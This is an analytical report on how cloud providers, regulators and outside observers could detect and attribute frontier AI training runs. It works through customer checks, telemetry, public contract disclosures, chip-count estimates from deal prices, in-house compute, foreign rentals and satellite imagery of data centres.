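Heim and colleagues propose a process in roughly this order. The provider first lists the hardware configurations that could efficiently train a frontier model. It then checks the identity of anyone who wants one, asks what it is for, and uses telemetry to check the answer. This order reduces false alarms. It also means the provider has to analyse detailed readings from only a few customers, which should make the process easier to defend to the others.

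The approach works as long as few customers could train a frontier model. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host such a run, and Heim and colleagues expect each provider to have few customers with enough capacity. The first assumption will probably hold for some time because hosting a frontier run is expensive. The second is less certain, since 10^26 operations get cheaper every year. If 1,000 customers had large contracts and still only 20 of them were frontier developers, the same 95% test would raise 49 false alarms, and only 28% of its alarms would be correct. A provider can prevent this by raising the order size that triggers a check as frontier training runs grow.

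### Which evidence answers which question

Contracts are the best evidence of who could train a frontier model. They are hard to falsify, exist before the run starts and let the provider rule out nearly all of its customers. Anthropic evidently thinks orders are revealing. Forlini reports that the company's filing warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, may "gain insight" into its computing needs.

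Contracts are poor evidence of who is training, and they are becoming less reliable for the biggest developers. Anthropic has built software that decides which chips and which company's cloud to use for each job. Amazon may therefore know how many chips Anthropic has reserved but not whether the next Claude model will train on them or on Google's. Only machine telemetry from the provider that hosts the run can settle that.

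Bills for reserved capacity don't show how much computing a run has used, because they include idle hours. Heim and colleagues therefore distinguish a theoretical compute budget, calculated from the chips' speed and the hours, from an empirical one, based on measurements. Accelerators have counters that record how many instructions they perform, and providers can also make rougher estimates from memory traffic or power draw. Power is the least precise of these because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

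Even an exact count of operations covers all of a customer's work, so the provider still has to divide it between jobs. If a customer's chips performed 10^26 operations in a quarter and one training run accounted for 60% of them, the run used 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below a 10^26 threshold that the customer's total would have reached.

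## Reading public deals from the outside

Researchers and journalists can't see a provider's order book, but publicly listed companies have to disclose a fair amount about their big deals. Outsiders can often use these disclosures to estimate how many accelerators a deal buys, usually to within a factor of two. It is harder to find out who will use the accelerators, and public documents rarely show whether the customer plans a large training run.

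### What companies publish and when

The table covers companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, including CoreWeave, IREN and Boost Run, a small cloud provider founded in 2024.

| Document | What an outsider learns | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a material contract | Usually both parties, the value and the length | Four business days after signing |
| The contract itself, filed with a later report | Chip type, tests, delivery dates and exit rights, with some numbers blacked out | Up to about six months |
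| Revenue contracted but not yet delivered | One total for all customers | About six weeks after the quarter ends |
| Customer-concentration note | Each big customer's share of revenue, often without a name | Six weeks after a quarter, two to three months after a year |
| Loan agreement | Amount, interest rate and sometimes the customer contract behind the loan | Usually after the customer signs |
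| Press release | Whatever the company chooses | Whenever the company chooses |

The notice is the fastest of these, but it has a large gap. The rule exempts contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless the company depends heavily on them. Renting out computers is ordinary business for Amazon or Microsoft, so either could sign a frontier developer without filing a notice. A provider the size of Boost Run would have to file one for a half-billion-dollar customer. Public information is therefore most complete for small providers, which are the least likely to host a record-sized run.

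Filed contracts contain more detail but often omit the numbers most useful for estimating a cluster's size. In *GPU Cluster Acceptance, Explained*, Sean (2026) reviewed IREN's contract with Microsoft and Boost Run's with the Canadian AI developer Cohere. IREN's contract names the tests the cluster must pass, including one of how fast the GPUs exchange data. The companies blacked out the pass marks and the minimum number of GPUs that must be ready before Microsoft's five-day test period begins.

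Remaining performance obligations, the revenue from services contracted but not yet delivered, are more useful for following a provider over time. CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026) lists $60.7 billion at the end of 2025, four times the figure a year earlier, with an average contract length of about five years. The total had reached $103.7 billion by 30 June 2026, according to Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026).

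An outsider can estimate new orders by adding the revenue earned in a period to the rise in the contracted total. CoreWeave's total rose by $43 billion in the first half of 2026 while it earned $4.7 billion, so new orders were up to about $48 billion. The estimate is slightly high because some of the revenue came from on-demand customers who hadn't committed in advance. It also combines all customers. At $3 per accelerator-hour over five years, $103.7 billion would rent about 790,000 accelerators, which could be one developer's fleet or modest clusters for a hundred companies.

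Loan documents offer a clue about the kind of customer. CoreWeave mostly pays for its hardware with debt backed by customer contracts, and Cape Fear Advisors found that lenders to CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale set borrowing limits by contracted revenue. It also reports that IREN borrowed $3.6 billion against its Microsoft contract at a little over 7%, and $2.4 billion at 9% for customers without an investment-grade credit rating. A large loan at the higher rate could point to a young AI company, but many other companies also have weak credit.

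### From price to chips

Most announcements give a price and a length. An outsider can turn these into a number of accelerators:

accelerators = contract value ÷ hours in the term ÷ price per accelerator-hour

Boost Run's contract with Cohere is a good example because it is public and fairly simple. It is worth $525.6 million and covers each rack of machines for about five years, according to Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*. Five years is 43,800 hours, so Cohere will pay about $12,000 an hour once all the racks are running. At an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, that would rent about 4,000 accelerators.

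The hourly figure is exactly $12,000, which suggests that the companies set the price by the hour, though it could be a coincidence. The racks probably won't all start on the same day. This doesn't change the estimate of the full cluster, since each rack has its own five-year term, but Cohere will have fewer machines at first.

Sean identifies the hardware as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a Blackwell rack with 72 GPUs, so 4,000 accelerators would be 55 or 56 racks. Each rack performs 0.36 × 10^18 operations a second in 8-bit training, according to Particle.news' *CoreWeave Debuts Nvidia Blackwell Ultra AI Superchips in Cloud*. That is 5 × 10^15 per GPU, or about 2.5 × 10^15 in 16-bit work. At 35% of the 16-bit peak, 4,000 GPUs could perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. This is slightly more than GPT-4 took, nearly three times 10^25 and about a quarter of 10^26.

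In theory, the GPUs could perform up to 7.8 × 10^25 16-bit operations or 1.6 × 10^26 8-bit operations by running at full speed for all 90 days. To pass 10^26 operations, they would have to average 64% of their peak 8-bit speed over that period, nearly twice the highest rate assumed for a well-run cluster.

The weak point in these estimates is the assumed price per GPU-hour. One public deal allows a check because it includes the number of GPUs. HIVE, a Canadian computing company, agreed to supply 2,304 Grace Blackwell GPUs to Bell Canada and Cohere for three years for about $220 million, according to Particle.news' *HIVE Wins $220M Bell‑Cohere Sovereign AI GPU Contract*. That is about $3.63 per GPU-hour. Someone who knew only the total price and the term, and assumed $3 per GPU-hour, would have estimated 2,790 GPUs, which is 21% too many.

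Prices vary much more than that across the market. The next table recalculates the Cohere estimate at prices from other deals. The IREN and Nscale prices per megawatt come from Cape Fear Advisors, and I convert them at 2 kilowatts per GPU, as before. The last column assumes the same chip running at 35% of its 16-bit peak.

| Price per GPU-hour | Where the price comes from | GPUs Cohere would get | Operations in 90 days |
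|---|---|---|---|
| $2.20 | IREN to Microsoft, five years | 5,400 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| $3.00 | Assumption, close to Nscale's average of about $3.07 | 4,000 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| $3.63 | HIVE to Bell and Cohere, three years | 3,300 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| $5.27 | SpaceX to Anthropic, 90-day exit | 2,300 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| $11.46 | SpaceX to Google, 90-day exit | 1,050 | 0.7 × 10^25 |

The estimated number of GPUs varies fivefold, but this barely changes the conclusion about how large a training run Cohere could complete. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, Cohere would need 14,700 GPUs at 82 cents an hour each, or 7,350 at $1.63 if it trained in 8-bit numbers. Neither price is plausible for new Blackwell hardware. At any of the long-contract prices, the cluster could perform 10^25 operations in that time.

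Google pays SpaceX more than twice as much per GPU-hour as Anthropic does, although both contracts have the same exit terms. An outsider who used one contract's price to estimate the other's would therefore be wrong by more than a factor of two. Both prices are probably the wrong comparison for a five-year contract, because short commitments cost more.

Two details of the Cohere contract affect the estimate in opposite directions. The contract covers related services as well as GPUs, which leaves less money for the GPUs themselves. Cohere can also prepay part of the price, and customers who prepay often get a discount, in which case the same money would pay for more GPUs.

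The 90-day limit also makes the conclusion look stronger than it is. In nine months, 4,000 of these GPUs could perform about 8 × 10^25 operations, and in 11 months they would reach 10^26. Cohere could in principle train a model above the threshold on this cluster alone if it were willing to run it for that long. With 8-bit arithmetic, it could finish in under six months.

The contract isn't all of Cohere's capacity, either. HIVE's GPUs are due to go live in late 2026 or early 2027 and would bring the total to about 6,300. Buck reports in *Thousands of NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs Now Live at CoreWeave* that Cohere was also one of the first customers to train and run models on Blackwell GPUs at CoreWeave. HIVE's cluster is meant to host Cohere's models for businesses in Canada, so it may not be available for training. Even so, an estimate of what Cohere could train should start with the total.

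Cohere's deal with Boost Run was public by 9 October 2026, and Cohere expects to start accepting racks in the second quarter of 2027, so outside observers get a decent warning of six to nine months. The GPUs may never arrive, though, because Cohere can cancel and get its prepayment back if Boost Run has not delivered a minimum amount by 15 July 2027.

An outsider can check this later in Boost Run's results, because Boost Run can't charge the monthly fee for a rack until Cohere accepts it. If Cohere accepted every rack, the contract would add about $26 million to Boost Run's quarterly revenue. A much smaller rise would mean that many racks were late or had failed their tests.

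### Akamai's unnamed customer

Cohere's name was on the contract, but other large customers prefer to stay anonymous. On 7 May, Akamai (2026), best known for delivering web pages and protecting them from attack, announced in its first-quarter results that a "leading, U.S. based frontier model provider" had committed $1.8 billion over seven years to Akamai's cloud business. On the call with investors, its chief executive, Tom Leighton, declined to give more detail, citing confidentiality, according to Barchart's *Akamai Technologies Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*.

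Bloomberg and The Information identified the customer as Anthropic about a day after Akamai announced the deal, as ComplexDiscovery's *What Akamai’s reported Anthropic deal means for legal-AI vendor risk* (2026) recounts. Akamai's description of the customer fit perhaps half a dozen companies, and the deal was large enough to send Akamai's shares up about 27%, which gave reporters a reason to look. In August, Akamai (2026) announced another unnamed customer, a US technology company that will spend over $600 million in four years on developing robots, a description that fits many more companies.

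The same conversion gives $29,400 an hour for the Anthropic deal, or about 9,800 accelerators at $3 an hour each. If they were Blackwell GPUs in one cluster, they could perform about 6.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Akamai's spending plans give a second estimate. The company expected to spend $800 million to $825 million on equipment and construction over 12 months. IREN's servers for Microsoft cost about $58,000 per GPU, assuming 2 kilowatts each, so Akamai's budget would cover at most about 14,000 GPUs. The two estimates agree reasonably well, considering how crude the methods are.

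The deal is probably for inference, although on price alone it looks like a cluster that could train a model several times the size of GPT-4. Leighton describes Akamai's plan as a "distributed grid for AI inference", with computing close to users so that answers arrive faster. Akamai runs its cloud services from many locations, which makes its network poorly suited to pre-training. Anthropic was also severely short of capacity to serve its users that spring.

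This evidence is circumstantial. Akamai has not published which of its services Anthropic will use, and the contract may include ordinary processors and storage, which would mean fewer GPUs. Anthropic could also use scattered GPUs for part of its reinforcement learning. Still, the contract is most likely not for training, though a reader who knew only that a frontier developer had spent $1.8 billion would have guessed that it was.

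Readers can also easily exaggerate how much one deal reveals. Akamai's contract is about 0.3% of the computing and infrastructure commitments in Anthropic's stock market filing.

### CoreWeave's largest customers

The customer named in a filing can also mislead, because it may not be the company that uses the capacity. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, or roughly $3.4 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That capacity could have been for Microsoft's own products, Azure's customers or OpenAI, and the revenue share doesn't show which. There is the same uncertainty about the machines Microsoft rents from IREN. CoreWeave's annual report lists Microsoft as a competitor, which makes sense if Microsoft also sells cloud capacity.

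Someone who assumed that the customer was the developer could have credited Microsoft with another company's training run. The reverse mistake is also possible, because Microsoft trains its own models.

In its 2026 quarterly reports, CoreWeave stopped naming its largest customers and now calls them A to D. US accounting rules require a company to disclose the share of revenue from any customer that provides at least 10%, but not the customer's name. CoreWeave's top customer provided 45% of revenue in the first quarter and 36% in the second, an average of 40% for the half-year. The letters may refer to different companies in different periods, so readers can't safely follow "customer A" through the year.

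A customer's share of revenue can fall while its spending rises. CoreWeave's top customer accounted for 72% of revenue in the first half of 2025, but total revenue more than doubled over the following year. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the largest customer's spending rose from about $1.6 billion to between $1.84 billion and $1.88 billion. At $3 an hour, the later amount would rent around 140,000 accelerators, nearly four times the 37,000 H100s in the example run. The filing shows that one customer rents enough from CoreWeave to train a frontier model, but doesn't identify that customer.

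Concentration notes also come out so late that they are almost useless as a warning, though they can support a finding about a past run. A 90-day run that started on 1 April 2026 would have ended on 29 June, about six weeks before CoreWeave published its second-quarter results around 12 August.

Even a complete list of customers wouldn't show whether they were using the capacity for training or inference. CoreWeave advertises that customers can move capacity between the two "seamlessly" as their needs change.

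### Common errors when adding up deals

Headline totals can include capacity that the customer has only promised to buy under certain conditions, or may never want. The clearest case is Nvidia's $6.3 billion order from CoreWeave, under which Nvidia will buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers, according to OODA Loop's *CoreWeave, Nvidia sign $6.3 billion cloud computing capacity order*. At $3 per accelerator-hour, $6.3 billion converts to 2.1 billion accelerator-hours, enough for dozens of runs of 10^26 operations. Nvidia gets none of those hours if CoreWeave sells all the capacity to other customers.

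Some reported totals omit recent commitments. CoreWeave (2026) reported a backlog of about $104 billion for the end of June, which excluded more than $25 billion of commitments that customers made just afterwards. The backlog reached about $132.5 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

Backlog is also a slightly looser measure than remaining performance obligations. According to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* (2026), backlog adds estimated revenue that depends on CoreWeave managing to deliver. The two figures were almost the same in June, but they may differ more for a provider with many unfinished sites.

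Resale creates double counting. If CoreWeave rents machines to Microsoft, and Microsoft rents the same machines to an AI developer, CoreWeave's backlog includes the first contract and Microsoft's includes the second. Adding the backlogs together counts those chips twice. Nvidia's guarantee can cause the same problem, because another customer may already have rented the capacity it covers. Counting physical sites avoids this, as does counting only the contract closest to the developer, but outsiders often don't know which contract that is.

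A contract between Rumble, a video and cloud company, and Together AI has several of these problems. Together AI will use Rumble's Blackwell GPUs to serve its own customers, who may include model developers, so the buyer is not the end user. Rumble also said that the contract could be extended and increased in value, according to SendTech Times, so the value at signing might be lower than the final value.

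The largest gap in the public record is deals that are never disclosed. Outsiders can learn about Rumble's deal because Rumble is a listed company. When a private provider contracts with a private developer, neither has to announce it, and the first public trace may be a lender's filing, a building permit or the finished model. The lack of a public deal is therefore very weak evidence that a developer has no large cluster.

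## Developers who never sign such a contract

The largest known training runs have mostly used chips owned by the developer's own company. Epoch AI has estimates of at least 3 × 10^25 training operations for 13 models. Five of these were trained on the developer's own hardware, and they account for about 72% of the operations across all 13. No provider sold the capacity for these five runs, so no sales team could have noticed them.

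Owning the chips is the simplest way to train without a new contract. A developer can also train under a contract that is several years old or in another company's name. The table gives an example of each case and the evidence that remains.

| How the developer gets its chips | Example | Remaining evidence | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own company owns them | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | Chip orders, power contracts, permits, satellite images | A site and its rough size |
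| An existing multi-year contract | OpenAI at Abilene | The original contract, then telemetry | The customer and its capacity, but no date for a run |
| Credits from an investor | Possibly Anthropic and Amazon | Capacity bookings, investment filings | Nearly as good as a paid contract |
| Its own chips in a landlord's building | SpaceXAI in Atlanta | The lease, the power supply, the chip order | A tenant and a number of megawatts |
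| A reseller or foreign subsidiary | Chinese companies in South-East Asia | The reseller's records, chip makers' sales by country | Often a country, seldom a user |
| Chinese clouds or chips | Huawei's site at Horinger | Satellite images, stock market documents | A site, or a company's yearly spending |
| A public supercomputer | Apertus, a Swiss model | The centre's records of who received time | The project and its hours |
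| Several providers at once | Anthropic, Meta | Each provider's part of the order | Complete only if someone adds up the parts |

### Companies that own their chips

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, trains its models on Google's own machines, so its training runs involve no quote, credit check or order form. The nearest equivalent to a contract is an internal decision about which team gets the chips.

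Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing, had about 2.9 million between them. Meta and SpaceXAI also rent a little, which leaves in-house chips supplying about half of the five developers' computing. The same calculation gives 57% for the end of 2024, so the in-house share may be falling, but the estimates are too rough to be sure. The 90% range for DeepMind alone is 1.0 million to 2.55 million.

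Epoch AI estimated that DeepMind used between 32% and 67% of Google's working chips. The range is wide because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips. Epoch AI relied mainly on two figures. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing went to its cloud business in 2025, but that half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's own Gemini models. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending $16.8 billion that year on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, but that line also pays for staff and data.

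A developer can also switch between renting and owning its compute from one model to the next. In 2024, xAI trained Grok-2 on 20,000 H100s that it rented from Oracle. It then trained Grok-3 on its own cluster, Colossus, using about 15 times as many operations. Oracle's sales staff could have noticed the Grok-2 run but had no way to anticipate the larger one.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also move towards owning their computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says both are reportedly interested in doing so, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026. Some companies that own their computing also rent it. Meta signed several large cloud deals in 2025, and Google, which probably owns more AI computing than any other company, agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026. Cloud providers may therefore still gain customers among developers that have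 their own data centres.

### Old contracts and computing credits

OpenAI owns almost no chips, but it can start a very large training run without a new deal. It reportedly rents mostly through long-term contracts, so Epoch AI assumes the chips stay in its fleet for several years. The 100,000 GPUs OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or a seventh of the fleet it had at the end of 2025.

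Astra and GPT-5.5 both used capacity at Abilene that probably came from Oracle's 2024 contract. If so, Oracle's sales staff saw one new deal for at least two large runs. As with any umbrella contract, Oracle could learn when each run began only from telemetry or by asking directly.

Computing credits cause a different problem because an investor that is also a cloud provider may supply part of its funding as credits, which the developer spends on the investor's machines. Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its main providers, and Microsoft has had the same two roles at OpenAI. The companies have published little about how much of the money came as credits, so neither case is a firm example.

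A customer who pays in credits still has to book the machines, so the provider has a record of the booking. A provider that searches only for large payments could miss it, because the money may appear in its investment accounts or nowhere. This gap is the easiest to close, because a provider that counts accelerator-hours would find the 79 million hours in the example run whoever paid for them.

Payments between these companies can also go both ways. Before 2026, Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own machines for its customers and gave OpenAI 20% of the revenue, and OpenAI paid nothing for the computing. Epoch AI's high estimate is that this capacity equalled about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI would not have placed an order for it. But the machines were serving users, and OpenAI may have had no power to switch them to training, so the lack of an order probably didn't hide any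 training runs.

### Tenants with their own chips

Some developers own their chips but put them in another company's building. Globaia, which maps data centres using Epoch AI's data, lists 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s owned by SpaceXAI at a QTS site in Atlanta. QTS is the landlord, so it presumably has no accelerators to sell.

At 35% of peak, those H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days and 9 × 10^25 in nine months. The site could therefore train a model with somewhat more compute than GPT-4 used in about 90 days, but it could not finish a run of 10^26 operations in nine months unless the chips ran unusually well.

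The landlord can make a similar estimate from the lease. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of server and network power, and a Blackwell chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts. The example run would need 54 megawatts of H100s or 31 megawatts of Blackwell chips. A landlord who knows only the megawatts can't tell which chips the tenant has installed, or whether they are AI chips at all, so the lease gives only an upper limit on the tenant's AI computing capacity.

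Epoch AI notes that data-centre builders or outside investors own part of some xAI sites, often through a company set up for the purpose, and that the same will be true of Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building. Such a company has to make an agreement with the developer that uses the chips. That agreement may be as detailed as a cloud contract, but investors and lenders hold it, so a rule aimed at cloud sales teams would not cover them.

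### Resellers and rentals abroad

When the buyer is a reseller, as Microsoft is for some smaller clouds, the provider's records may not name the developer. A developer can also sign through a subsidiary in another country, and the provider then has to trace the subsidiary's ownership to identify the developer.

Policymakers have worried about this mainly in connection with China. Heim and Egan (2023) told the US Commerce Department in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that its export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them. Egan and Heim had made the same point two months earlier, citing a report titled *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, have since reportedly trained models in South-East Asian data centres run by non-Chinese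 companies.

The scale of these rentals is hard to establish. Epoch AI believes that most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China. It says these companies can also rent computing abroad, but doesn't estimate how much they rent. Its database of large sites includes two in Malaysia that belong to DayOne, a data-centre operator, though their location and size are not evidence that Chinese developers use them.

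Smuggled chips involve no rental contract, so checks on cloud customers would not find them. Epoch AI does not include smuggled chips in its estimates of Chinese computing.

Heim and Egan opposed a general ban on renting chips to Chinese customers. They thought rentals gave the US more control than exports, because a provider can cut off a rental at any time but an exporter can't take back a chip. They also expected a ban to push customers towards countries with looser rules. The argument about control is strongest for providers that answer to the US government, and weaker for an operator in a third country that owns its chips and has no American customers to lose.

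They also suggested collecting six-monthly totals of the computing that US providers contract to each region. A jump in small rentals from one country could mean developers were splitting a large run. It could also mean they were sending small jobs abroad to free their chips at home for training, in which case the rentals would be a sign of a run that no foreign provider hosts.

Regional totals can mislead because they count a subsidiary in Singapore as Singaporean unless somebody has checked who owns it. Heim and Egan were surprised that Singapore accounted for 15% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2023. A country that small is unlikely to use so many chips, so the figure may reflect where companies place orders more than where the chips run.

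### China's own clouds and public supercomputers

A developer that trains in China on a Chinese cloud may well sign a capacity contract, and the provider's staff would know as much about it as staff at an American provider would. But the contract gives no warning to anyone outside China, so American and European regulators get no more notice than if the developer had used its own chips.

China's domestic chips are probably good enough for runs of this size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei used 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train Pangu Ultra on its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. That is roughly 100,000 H100 equivalents, which could perform 10^26 operations in about a month if they ran as efficiently as a good cluster of H100s.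 Ascend chips may be less efficient, but a run three times as long would still fit within a normal training period.

Without a contract, the evidence of a training run tends to be coarse. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their computing costs in stock market filings, but only months after the runs, and private developers publish nothing similar.

Public supercomputers are a much smaller gap. Universities and government centres usually give researchers time on these machines after reviewing an application, so there is no sale. Apertus, an open model that Swiss researchers trained in 2025 on the public supercomputer Alps, is far smaller than the frontier models of its time. In Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, industry's share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The rest is spread over many machines and thousands of projects. Few commercial developers would accept how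 visible a frontier run on a public machine would be. The centre would have an application describing the project, and the run would take up so much of the machine that other researchers would notice their jobs waiting.

### Demand spread over several providers

Most large buyers use several providers for ordinary commercial reasons. A single provider may not have enough chips, and a developer with two suppliers can bargain with both. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave. In 2025, Meta reportedly signed deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius, a specialist AI cloud.

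Meta's deals are large enough that spreading them doesn't hide much. The next table converts the three deals with public lengths into chips at $1.34 per hour for each H100 equivalent, the middle of the range that Epoch AI assumes Meta pays.

| Meta's provider | Value and length | Per year | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion to the end of 2031 | $2.3 billion | 196,000 |
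| Google | $10 billion over six years | $1.6 billion | 136,000 |
| Nebius | $3 billion over five years | $0.6 billion | 51,000 |

Even the smallest deal could supply a training run of 10^26 operations in about nine weeks, so each provider could tell from its own contract that Meta was able to do one. But none of them could see Meta's total computing capacity or where it would train its next model.

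Splitting orders among providers matters more for a developer with just enough money for one run. Each order might look ordinary, so no provider would have a reason to ask questions. Heim and Egan proposed that providers share information about customers who come close to a reporting threshold. To avoid breaking competition law, the providers could use a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Or each provider could report to the government, which would do the comparison.

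Seferis and Fist examined whether such pooling could catch developers who split runs deliberately, and concluded that it probably could. They assume that there are few providers, and that each verifies its customers' identities and reports large jobs to the others or to a central body. They think most of the necessary data already exist and that the main obstacle is getting governments in the US, Europe and China to cooperate. They accept that a determined developer could still train a model in secret, as long as avoiding detection slows the run to three years or more, so that the model is out of date when it is finished.

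Seferis and Fist reached their conclusion by reasoning through possible cases and did not test their method on real customers. They deliberately prefer false alarms to missed runs, which is reasonable only while few companies can afford frontier training. They say the method could fail if developers learn to train frontier models on separate clusters that hardly communicate. The experiments they cite used four groups of eight GPUs, about a thousandth the scale of a frontier run. But that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since had strong commercial reasons to improve training across sites.

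Pooling also depends on every important provider taking part, because a customer trying to avoid detection could turn to a provider in a country outside the scheme. It would not cover Google's or SpaceXAI's in-house runs.

### How many large runs a provider could have noticed

The next table lists the 13 models that Epoch AI estimates were trained with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. All but Grok 4 come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, which runs to mid-2025. The last two columns give the likely owner of the hardware and whether that owner's sales staff could have noticed a new deal for the run.

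| Model | Operations | Who owned the hardware | New deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | The developer | No |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | The developer | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Providers, mainly Amazon and Google | Unclear |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Providers, mainly Microsoft | Unclear |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | The developer | No |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | The developer | No |
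| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Providers, mainly Amazon and Google | Unclear |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | The developer | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Providers, mainly Microsoft | Unclear |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Providers, mainly Amazon and Google | Unclear |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Not public, probably in China | Unclear |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Providers, mainly Amazon and Google | Unclear |
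| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Oracle | Yes |

Grok-2 is the only clear case. xAI was a young company, and it rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle in the year it released the model. Oracle's sales staff would almost certainly have noticed an order that large.

None of the six OpenAI and Anthropic models required a new contract for its training run. Claude Opus 4 would have needed about 55,000 H100s for 90 days, and Anthropic had around 209,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024. GPT-4.5 would have needed about 6% of OpenAI's fleet at that time. But both fleets were growing so fast, more than fourfold in 2025, that their cloud providers were constantly receiving new orders. The providers' sales staff must have known that a frontier developer was buying a lot of chips, though they probably couldn't have said which order was for which model, or whether it was for training at all.

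A strict count therefore gives one of the 13 runs, with about 2% of the operations. Counting every run on rented chips outside China gives seven of the 13, with 26% of the operations. The strict count is more relevant to someone who wants a separate warning for each run, and the broader count to someone who only wants to know which companies are capable of such a run.

The shares by operations depend heavily on a few models. Grok-3 and Grok 4 account for 62% of the total, and adding GPT-6 Astra at 9 × 10^26 operations would raise the rented share from 26% to 53%. The number of runs is steadier, but the order of the list is uncertain because many of Epoch AI's estimates are rough. Epoch AI also lists eight models that it believes passed 10^25 operations but whose compute it can't estimate. Four are Google's and four are OpenAI's, so including them would leave the split between owned and rented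 hardware about the same.

The fleet estimates similarly suggest that about half of the five largest American developers' computing is in-house. A monitoring scheme that relied only on new contracts would therefore miss roughly half of frontier capacity and have trouble attributing runs on much of the rest.

### What satellite images, permits and chip orders show

A company that trains on its own chips still needs a data centre to house them. Epoch AI finds large AI data centres by looking in satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment, then estimates how many chips that power could run. Its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

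Permit applications can give details that images can't show. In the United States, a data centre usually needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may include the number of generators, the owner's name and plans for more buildings. Combining sources also helps in estimating power. Epoch AI had six estimates for each building at Abilene, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

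For a new site, satellite images of construction give evidence about as early as a contract does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that large sites took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power. Land clearing at Abilene began in the same spring that Oracle signed with OpenAI. But construction gives early warning only once per site, because after the data centre opens, the developer can train one model after another there with no change visible from space.

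The method also works best for the biggest sites. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It lacks many sites below 100 megawatts, and the example run would fit in a building with about 54 megawatts of H100s. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips have no obvious cooling fans outside.

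Even a well-documented site may not have a known user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry lists Google-owned chips equivalent to about 199,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about 17 days. The entry names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. Google could instead be using the chips to select advertisements or serve cloud customers.

Company statements can fill some of these gaps, but they need checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of Colossus in Memphis and a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The images did not match the announcements at either site. The study recommends images as an independent check, which seems sensible because permits and press releases both describe plans.

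Chip orders measure quantity better than location. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That would be enough for 54 of the example runs at once. Nobody could infer a particular run from that figure, but a government that knew the total could tell whether a company's account of its fleet was plausible.

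### Treating in-house use as a sale

When Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks in 2023, they recognized that the checks could miss in-house computing. They suggested defining "compute provider" broadly enough to include companies that use their own chips above the threshold. These companies would monitor themselves and keep records, as a cloud provider does for its customers. Egan and Heim left the details to further research.

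A few months later, Heim and colleagues took a stricter position, arguing that an AI company should not be able to avoid the rules by calling its use internal or by failing to identify itself as a customer. They preferred the term "compute provider" to "cloud" partly because it also covers companies such as Meta that mostly supply computing to themselves.

Treating a company's own AI unit as a customer would bring the largest known runs into the scheme. SpaceX would have to record how many chips SpaceXAI received, from what date and for how long. The paperwork should be manageable, since SpaceX already does it for Anthropic and Google. An internal record might even be more useful than an outside contract, because the company knows what the chips are for.

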